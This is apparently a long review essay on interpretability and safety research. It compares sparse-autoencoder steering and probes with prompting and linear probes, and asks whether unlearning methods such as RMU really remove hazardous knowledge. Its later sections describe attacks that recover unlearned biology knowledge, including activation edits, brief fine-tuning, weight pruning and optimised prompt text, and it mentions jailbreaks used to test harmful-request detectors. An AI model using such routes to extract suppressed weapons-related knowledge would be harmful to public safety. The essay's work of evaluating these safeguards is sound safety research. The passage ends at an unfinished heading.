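*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) explains mathematically why a feature can track a behaviour without controlling it. Suppose an activation has two numbers that are equal on every natural prompt, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number will predict the output perfectly, but editing the first number alone will not change the output. No amount of data from natural prompts can show which number the output depends on, because the two are always equal on those prompts.

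The model's gradient can. It lists how much the output would change for a small change in each number of the activation. For an edit Δ to an activation h, the expected effect is approximately

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ·∇F(h),

where F is the output and ∇F(h) is the gradient. In the example the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so their dot product is 0, which is the right answer.

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction in four models on short tasks such as naming capitals and arithmetic. In one case, which they chose after seeing the results, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

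Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token and often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. A test of feature choice is more informative for steering. In 28 groups of candidate features, the gradient identified the one with the largest steering effect 16 times, the discovery score 3 times and the probe once.

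These results, from a separate team using a different measure, support Arad and colleagues' view that researchers should select features by their effects. But the gradient reliably predicts a feature's effect only when the steering is modest. At five times a feature's highest natural activation, the strength used in Anthropic's transit example, the prediction was very inaccurate for most features. Guo and colleagues measured the probability of short answers, and a feature with a large effect on those might still ruin a longer text. They did not compare steering with prompting.

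### A method that beat a prompt

The best result for SAE steering against prompting comes from November 2026. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used steering to control what kind of question a model asks about a debate topic, for example a question about causes or one about alternatives. The method combines many features instead of relying on one. It starts by measuring how often each feature is active in texts of the target kind and in texts of all kinds. If a feature is active in a share p of one set and a share q of the other, the distance between the sets on that feature is

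j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The distance is 0 when the feature is equally common in both sets, and 1 when it is always active in one and never in the other. The method sums the distances across all features and estimates how steering along each direction would change the total. It then selects features one at a time to bring the model's activity closer to the target. A second calculation excludes features that would move the model too far from ordinary text.

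Morise tested 200 topics and used another language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to sort each question into one of seven kinds. The table gives the share of Gemma 2 9B's questions that were of the intended kind, with steering at layer 31. The older SAE method picks the features whose average activity differs most between the two sets of texts.

| Kind of question | Prompt | New method | Older SAE method |
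|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 97.5% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Causes | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Scope | 25.5% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| Consequences | 100.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Implementation | 75.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Evidence | 91.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Alternatives | 91.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% |

The new method beat the prompt on five of the seven kinds of question. The older method beat it on four and tied on one, so much of the advantage does not depend on the information theory. Results were also mixed in Llama 3.1 8B, where the prompt beat steering 85.5% to 44.0% on questions about causes but lost 54.5% to 85.0% on questions about evidence.

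About three quarters of the new method's average lead in Gemma comes from scope questions, where the prompt did very badly. This is probably because the steering vector was made from examples that Qwen, the judge, had already approved. Morise had a language model write 16,000 questions of each kind and kept those that Qwen classified as intended. Qwen rejected 36% of the scope questions, compared with 2% to 11% of the others, so the definition it applied was evidently not the obvious one. That left more than 10,000 examples for the scope vector. The paper does not give the wording of the prompt, but a prompt that spelled out Qwen's definition might have done much better.

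The steering scores are also the best from 17 strengths and two settings of the limit on unusual text, chosen on the same 200 topics that produced the scores, whereas only one prompt was tried. Morise did not compare either method with an ordinary difference-in-means vector. With over 10,000 examples of each kind, such a vector might have worked just as well, in which case the SAE would have contributed nothing.

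### Side effects and whether they can be predicted

Strong steering makes text worse wherever the direction comes from. In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the relevance ratings of every steering method, and Morise also found that fluency fell at high strengths. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering features for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse more harmless requests. Its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning also fell, even though it never refused a test question, so the steering had affected abilities that seem to have little to do with refusing.

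Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether such effects can be predicted before steering. Duan took 300 features in each of four models, added each one at a fixed strength in many contexts, and measured whether it pushed next-word scores in a consistent direction and how many other features it disturbed in a later layer. The predictions used only measurements made before steering, such as how close other features' directions are to a feature's own and how strongly its direction favours particular words. In all four models, these predictions were more accurate than those based on how often or how strongly a feature is active.

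Duan then ranked features that the prediction model had not seen and steered with those at the top and bottom of the ranking, on new texts. The benefit varied by model:

- In GPT-2 small, the top features were more consistent and disturbed fewer others.
- In Pythia-70M, they were more consistent, but the difference in disturbance could have been chance.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, they disturbed 26% fewer features for the same size of effect but were not reliably more consistent.
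- In Gemma 2 2B, they disturbed 4% fewer and were no more consistent.

The most useful measurement also differed between models, so a team would have to refit the predictions for each new model and SAE. Even the top features were inconsistent in the two larger models. They averaged 0.22 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma, compared with 0.88 in Pythia, on a scale where 1 means that a feature always pushes the output along the same line. Disturbance in a later layer is also only a proxy for harm, and Duan did not rate the text itself. A feature could disturb many others without visibly changing the text, or disturb a few and cause a serious error.

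### Which comparisons are fair

AxBench is fairer to steering than its results might suggest. It tuned the steering methods over 14 strengths and did not tune the prompt at all, yet prompting still won easily. The SAE had no labelled examples in the main comparison, but this was not much of a handicap. Wu and colleagues put the cost of an example at less than 0.006 cents, so the training set for a concept cost under a cent. Not needing labelled data gives an SAE little advantage when a language model can write the labels so cheaply.

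The benchmark is less fair in limiting each SAE to one automatically labeled feature per concept. A stronger test would let researchers search the whole dictionary for the feature, or combination of features, that works best for each concept, and would count every concept in the final score. Arad and colleagues tested the pre-assigned features and dropped the weak ones, so their figures show how well SAE steering works when someone can choose concepts that suit it.

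Morise's comparison shows that steering with thousands of approved examples and many trial settings can beat one untuned prompt on a narrow task, which is useful to someone who has the examples. Attributing the win to SAE features would require a comparison with an ordinary steering vector made from the same texts. To show that steering beats prompting in general, the test would have to give prompts the same access to the judge's definitions and the same number of attempts.

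None of these comparisons with prompting includes a user who tries to talk the model out of its instructions, a situation where the argument for steering is stronger. Morise tested 100 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training and found that steering raised the safety ratings of the responses, but compared it only with other steering methods. A developer choosing a safeguard would also need to know how a carefully written safety prompt performs against the same attacks, and how many harmless requests each method refuses.

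## Whether sparse autoencoders beat linear probes and random features

Switching off an SAE feature changes an activation only where the feature is active. If a feature labeled "harmful request" is inactive on a third of harmful requests, switching it off has no effect on those requests, and it alters any harmless requests on which the feature is active by mistake. A feature that fails to track its concept is therefore a poor choice for editing. Good detection doesn't guarantee a good edit either, since Guo and colleagues showed that a feature can track a concept without controlling it.

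Detection is also easier to score than steering, because each example has a right answer and no judge has to rate the text. For detection, the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe on the model's ordinary activations.

### Probing 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, recorded the last token's activation at layer 20, and trained probes to predict the answer from it.

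Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Five baseline methods, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, used the raw activation instead. Each probe was scored by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

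Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a user who has to choose a probe before seeing the test results. They picked the method with the best score on separate validation data and recorded its test score, first with only the five ordinary methods available and then with SAE probes added. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would have overstated their performance. With the validation step, adding SAE probes can lower the test score. If an SAE probe beats the best ordinary method by 0.91 to 0.90 on the validation data but trails it by 0.87 to 0.89 on the test, the user picks the SAE probe and the test score drops by 0.02.

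This happened under normal conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples. The rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find that surprising with so much data. They expected SAEs to be more useful when data are poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less room to learn accidents of the training set. So they made the tasks harder in four ways:

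- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% of the examples were "yes".
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Distribution shift: on eight datasets, the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance through translation or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise. Under distribution shift, they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, and the SAE probe often did worse.

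One of the shifted tasks, detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", shows why. A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. Switching this feature off would therefore change nothing in French. Other features do work across languages, such as the coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found active in English, German and Japanese, but a feature's English label does not show whether it will.

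Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features were hurting the SAE probes' performance. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance and dropped the low-ranked ones. The AUC on shifted data rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The drop came mainly from relevant features that stopped working on the new texts.

### How stronger baselines removed the early successes

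After a two-week research sprint, Kantamneni and Engels initially reported that probes trained on SAE features were competitive with ordinary probes on about 60 datasets. They were most excited about using the features to find faults in data. They later added a note that their results had become substantially more negative. Each time an SAE looked useful, a better baseline removed most or all of its advantage.

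In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset about misuse of biology. Their SAE probe used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

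But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Anthropic's ordinary probes had used the whole text by taking the highest value of each activation dimension across tokens, which works poorly because individual dimensions have no particular meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their ordinary probes learn which tokens matter, SAE probes won on about five of the 60 datasets (8.7%), down from about twelve. They did not have Anthropic's data, so the original result may still be correct for that dataset.

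Finding faulty data was another task that a simpler method could do without an SAE. One SAE feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, yet it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and the feature was often right. By the majority vote of three language models, about 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that logistic regression could also pick out mislabeled sentences, though the feature was right considerably more often on those sentences. A classifier built on one feature probably has little room to fit wrong labels, which is the benefit Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped to see more generally.

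One possible objection is that the SAEs were not good enough. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time, too small to be statistically significant. They also mention another team whose modified SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets, although that team compared them only with probes that read one token. More tuning might produce an SAE probe that beats the baselines, but Kantamneni and colleagues ask researchers to put the same effort into the alternatives.

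### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to a real safeguard. They wanted a probe that detects when a user asks for help with something harmful, even in unfamiliar wording.

They trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, on 4,046 prompts from public datasets of harmful and harmless requests. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

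An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE feature fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, thinking that a probe with few features would ignore superficial patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

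Limiting the probe to a few features explains only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which combines all the active features. Its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones than that of a linear probe on the original activation. A drop of 0.048 from an AUC of 0.999 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in twenty, instead of about one in a thousand. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, so a developer who tested only on familiar ones would hardly have noticed the loss.

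The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe also benefited from changes the team made to the data after inspecting SAE features. One of the best features at separating the two sets of prompts was active on question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, so the probe couldn't rely on them either.

Smith and colleagues found these results disheartening but not enough on their own to change direction. They based their decision to cut back SAE research also on negative results from AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues, and a study of unlearning, and on the small number of convincing successes. They suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling model behaviour and faults in datasets, and thought it worthwhile to study what caused SAEs' limitations.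 Like some defenders of SAEs, they also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE would have outperformed the methods it was compared with.

The two studies agree, but they are not independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both studies relied mainly on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B and the same family of public SAEs. Their conclusion has some support beyond this overlap. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on Llama 3.1 8B, and Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a separate organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

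### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE feature can be meaningful even if a linear probe outperforms it, because only the probe is trained on labels. Random controls address the more basic question of whether the usual signs of a good SAE appear even when there is no learned structure to find.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model read texts that activated the feature and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens were ones that activated the feature.

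In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained ones. A model with random weights produces gibberish, so editing its features could not steer its text towards anything. A high description score is therefore poor evidence that a feature is worth editing.

Random networks can produce describable features because text is already structured. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero and D holds the directions. A layer with random weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few strengths active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks preserve this kind of structure and may even increase it. When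 they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the descriptions did little better than chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens in all layers.

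Heap and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs can find real structure in trained models. In networks trained to play chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. Useful chess concepts such as a fork do not correspond to single symbols the way many language concepts correspond to words, so an SAE can recover less from a random network.

### Recovering known features

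The true features of a language model are unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from chosen features. Three of them reconstructed the data well enough to explain 71% of its variance, but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, recovered 43%.

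An SAE that may use many features at once can often reconstruct activations with the wrong features. For example, if the true feature is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.2, 1.6) is twice that feature, but it also equals 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). Both reconstructions are exact, so only the number of active features, one in the first and two in the second, distinguishes them.

The artificial features were active independently of each other, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues think that correlated features would only make the task harder. In a second artificial benchmark, which had correlated features, TopK again did best. A theoretical analysis by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, also finds that unless the true features are extremely sparse, standard SAEs generally fail to recover them, shrinking some and losing others.

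### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on real activations, alongside three restricted versions. The first had random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. The second could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third could learn its directions, but a fixed random rule determined when each feature was active.

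In their summary, the best handicapped versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The editing test measures whether one fact can be changed without changing related ones. For example, researchers copy some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. These results are for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

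| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random starts | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random activity | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The probing score of 0.69 came from a version with fixed random directions, and the editing score of 0.73 came from one whose directions could change slightly. The probing result is more troubling for SAEs because, with tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, one will often track a concept almost as well as the best trained feature.

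The editing result is less damaging to SAEs than it looks. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fixed random directions scored 0.55, barely above that. At the other layers tested, in Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53. The handicapped versions came close to them there, but none of the SAEs edited much.

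The version that did match the trained SAE on editing is also not really random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could align these features with concepts far better than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with such a concept. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so the result weakened but did not disappear.

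Across three training runs per SAE, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With so few runs, a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real. Training usually helps, but often by less than people would expect from a method meant to find the model's own concepts.

The claims in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* became narrower between versions. The February 2026 abstract gave the 9% figure for SAEs in general and concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference limits the 7% to 9% range to three of the four designs and concludes that current evaluation metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. A revision from November still carries the older abstract, but its discussion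 describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because a test that random features nearly pass cannot show whether trained features are real.

### Whether very large activations explain the failures

SAEs' poor results may have a technical explanation. Some language models produce a few enormous activation values, mostly in the same direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) found that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE can therefore get an excellent reconstruction score by reconstructing that direction well and everything else badly.

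If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is larger than the reported unexplained share by a factor of about

1 / (1 − w).

In GPT-2, w = 0.97, so the factor is about 33. In Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

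Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. The features ranked most important also became more consistent between training runs.

Excluding features aligned with the dominant direction helped with one kind of intervention. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the 50 most important and edited them to switch a sentence between "is" and "are". With the usual ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. Excluding the aligned features raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. Some edits in these models may therefore have failed because the chosen features mainly reconstruct the dominant direction.

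Massive activations explain much less of SAEs' failure to beat linear probes. Averaged over four classification tasks, the remedy changed the accuracy of SAE probes by less than one percentage point in every model. Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. also mainly used Gemma 2 9B, where the problem is mild. Its dominant direction has the smallest share of the ten models, and its public SAEs show almost no gap between the two ways of measuring error. In Gemma 2 2B, the edits between "is" and "are" succeeded 64% to 65% of the time with or without the remedy. Massive activations also cannot account for the 7% to 9% recovery rate, because those data did not come from a language model.

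### What the controls mean for discovery

The probing studies partly support Peng and colleagues' case for using SAEs to find unknown concepts. At Google DeepMind, a feature revealed the problem with question marks, which nobody there was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI writing. A punctuation feature separated the two because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

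Researchers could reach the same conclusion without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. But this takes more work and tends to expose only the strongest pattern, whereas an SAE can list several separate ones. An SAE is therefore convenient here, and valuable if a flaw in the data is less obvious than other patterns.

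The random controls matter little when an SAE is used to find faults in data, because anyone can check for those faults by reading the data. Smith and colleagues note that the SAE can even come from a different model than the one researchers plan to train. The controls matter more for claims that the model itself uses a concept, because SAEs on random networks also yield features with convincing descriptions. Token measurements by Heap and colleagues suggest that abstract features in late layers are the least likely to come from text alone.

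Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues tested discovery directly. Researchers could do so by giving the same headlines or prompts to a trained SAE and to one with fixed random directions, then counting how many suggestions from each hold up on new data. If the random version did as well, SAEs could still be an easy way to generate ideas, but their success would no longer be evidence that training had found the model's own concepts.

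## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

A probe can flag a question about biological weapons, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a user who gets past the probe can obtain it. Developers hope unlearning will remove the knowledge so that nobody can extract it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights afterwards no longer depend on which year was true. In symbols,

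I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers usually rely on quizzes. An unlearned model should do badly on questions about the unwanted topic and do as well as before on everything else. As recently as May 2026, *Unlearners Can Lie* described accuracy on the standard quiz as reflecting whether a model has "truly forgotten" the knowledge.

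### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

That quiz comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced the unlearning method RMU. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The paper's conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so that the quiz does not help anyone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

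RMU retrains a model on two sets of text, one hazardous and one harmless. For biology, the hazardous set consists of research papers on the same subjects as the questions, and the harmless set comes from Wikipedia. The method never uses the questions themselves. Training minimises

L = mean over hazardous tokens of ‖h′ − cu‖² + α × mean over harmless tokens of ‖h′ − h‖².

Here h is the original model's activation at a chosen layer, and h′ is the activation of the model being retrained. The vector u is the fixed random direction, scaled to length 1. The constant c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to preserve the activations on harmless text.

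Suppose a hazardous token has the activation (2, 1), with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 100. The first term pulls the activation towards (60, 80), which is far too large for the later layers to process properly. In practice, RMU needs to change the weights of only three layers.

Li and colleagues reported these accuracies, with MMLU as the test of other knowledge:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
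|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the right answers off the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They concluded from this that RMU does not merely hide the knowledge superficially. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would extract the answer, which succeeded on the original Yi model in under 50 steps but had not succeeded on the unlearned one after 2,500. This test used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

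Because RMU changes so few layers, Li and colleagues said that it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. They also excluded further training from the attacks they claimed to resist, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it releases a model.

### Whether the scores return and what else changes

RMU's low scores have held up well. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the published Zephyr model and measured 29.9% accuracy on biology and 57.1% on MMLU, almost the same as the original figures. Deeb and Roger found that RMU also lowered accuracy on Llama 3 8B, which the original paper had not covered.

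Other methods do less well when researchers limit the side effects. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Gemma 2 2B and allowed each to reduce the model's MMLU accuracy by at most 1%. The test used only biology questions that the original model reliably got right, so accuracy started at 100%. Gradient ascent lowered it to 99%, a variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) to 98%, and RMU to 50%. Łucki and colleagues used NPO to lower Zephyr's accuracy on the full biology quiz to 29.5%, but its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to 52.1%.

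An average over many subjects can hide serious damage to one of them. RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU accuracy by only one percentage point, but *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) lists the model's virology score after unlearning as 25.9%, about what guessing would give. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if all counted equally, a 40-point drop in one would lower the average by 0.7 points. Li and colleagues had reported the losses in virology and computer security themselves, but the headline scores did not reveal them.

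Low quiz scores can also have causes other than forgetting. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that a small Gemma model chose option A on 62% of questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. A model that always picks the same letter will score about 25% whatever it knows. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* also tested simple prompting, which removes nothing from a model. On the biology questions, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly more than an unlearning method that had cut Zephyr's score from 63.7% to 50.2%. RMU cut it much further, to 31.2%, but the prompting result shows that accuracy can fall by more than 13 points without any knowledge being removed.

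### Unlearning with SAE features

Farrell and colleagues hoped that sparse autoencoders would make unlearning easier to inspect. They recorded how often each feature was active on hazardous papers and on Wikipedia text, and discarded any feature active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens. They ranked the remaining features by how often each was active on the hazardous papers and kept the top 10, 20 or 50. Whenever one of these features was active, they set it to a fixed negative value.

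Farrell and colleagues scored only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which excludes most lucky guesses. The first-generation Gemma 2B answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, but only 172 in every order.

In one of their examples, they took a feature that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation and tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. When they set it to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. The large negative value probably pushed the model towards a different answer rather than making it forget the right one. If the model had depended on the feature to recall the answer, setting it to zero should have made the right answer less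 likely, and a model that had lost the fact should have become unsure.

A random control supports this explanation in one of the two models. Farrell and colleagues still used the selected features to decide when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions worked much less well than the original ones. In the older Gemma 2B, they worked just as well, so the SAE seems to have served mainly to detect biology questions, after which almost any large push would have spoiled the answer.

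SAE unlearning hurt Gemma 2 2B's performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but it hurt the prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the side effects of SAE unlearning were similar to RMU's or larger, and that SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve a lot. They also pointed out that the method changes only activations, so the knowledge remains in the weights.

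### How much knowledge returns

Łucki and colleagues tried to recover the biology knowledge from Zephyr after RMU and after NPO. For comparison, they trained a third version to refuse questions on the same topics, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard safety method that isn't generally expected to remove knowledge. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each kind of attack restored, calculated from their scores.

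| Kind of attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing activations while the model runs | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Brief further training on unrelated text | 92% | 66% | 80% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Adding optimised text to the prompt | 70% | 47% | 58% |

The most successful attack on the RMU model raised its accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. Every attack in the table recovered more of the knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained one. NPO resisted the attacks better. Łucki and colleagues took this as a sign that it might unlearn more deeply, though it had damaged the model's other knowledge more than RMU had. Further training on a larger amount of unrelated text restored the lost accuracy in all three versions.

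Most of these attacks could not have taught the model anything about dangerous biology. The further training used material that the unlearning procedure was supposed to preserve, and the other attacks did not train the weights. The answers must therefore have been in the model already.

The probes in the original paper had missed the knowledge that remained after RMU. Łucki and colleagues also recovered only about 6% of the lost accuracy when they read answers directly from the activations at each layer. RMU disrupts the activations while the model processes a hazardous question, so reading them reveals little, even though the weights still contain the knowledge. The automated prompt search had failed for a similar reason. Łucki and colleagues report that RMU's noise interferes with the standard version, and that their adapted version succeeded.

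RMU makes a model write gibberish on hazardous topics, and the prompts that restored the most quiz accuracy did not always restore readable text. Other prompts restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong. The recovered quiz scores are good evidence that the weights still hold the knowledge, but weaker evidence that an attacker could get reliable instructions from the model.

Deeb and Roger worked on the problem at the same time and used a different test. They took a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the held-out facts should come from knowledge that the model still had. Their measure was

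recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

One study applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: a form of gradient ascent, training on wrong answers, and RMU. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. In one test with more aggressive RMU, accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, but retraining still restored most of the unlearned facts.

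The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53% after retraining, the rate would be 88%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from each score leaves 28 out of 35, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The result was different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger taught the model made-up birth years for made-up people and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned these birth years scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Recently learned facts seem easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts could therefore overestimate how well it works on real ones.

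Deeb and Roger also ran their test on the public Zephyr model and recovered most of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Two separate teams therefore reached the same conclusion about the same model with different methods. A failed attack would have been harder to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger note, facts that are each hidden in a different place might survive unlearning and still not return after the model is retrained on other facts.

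### Whether locating a fact helps to remove it

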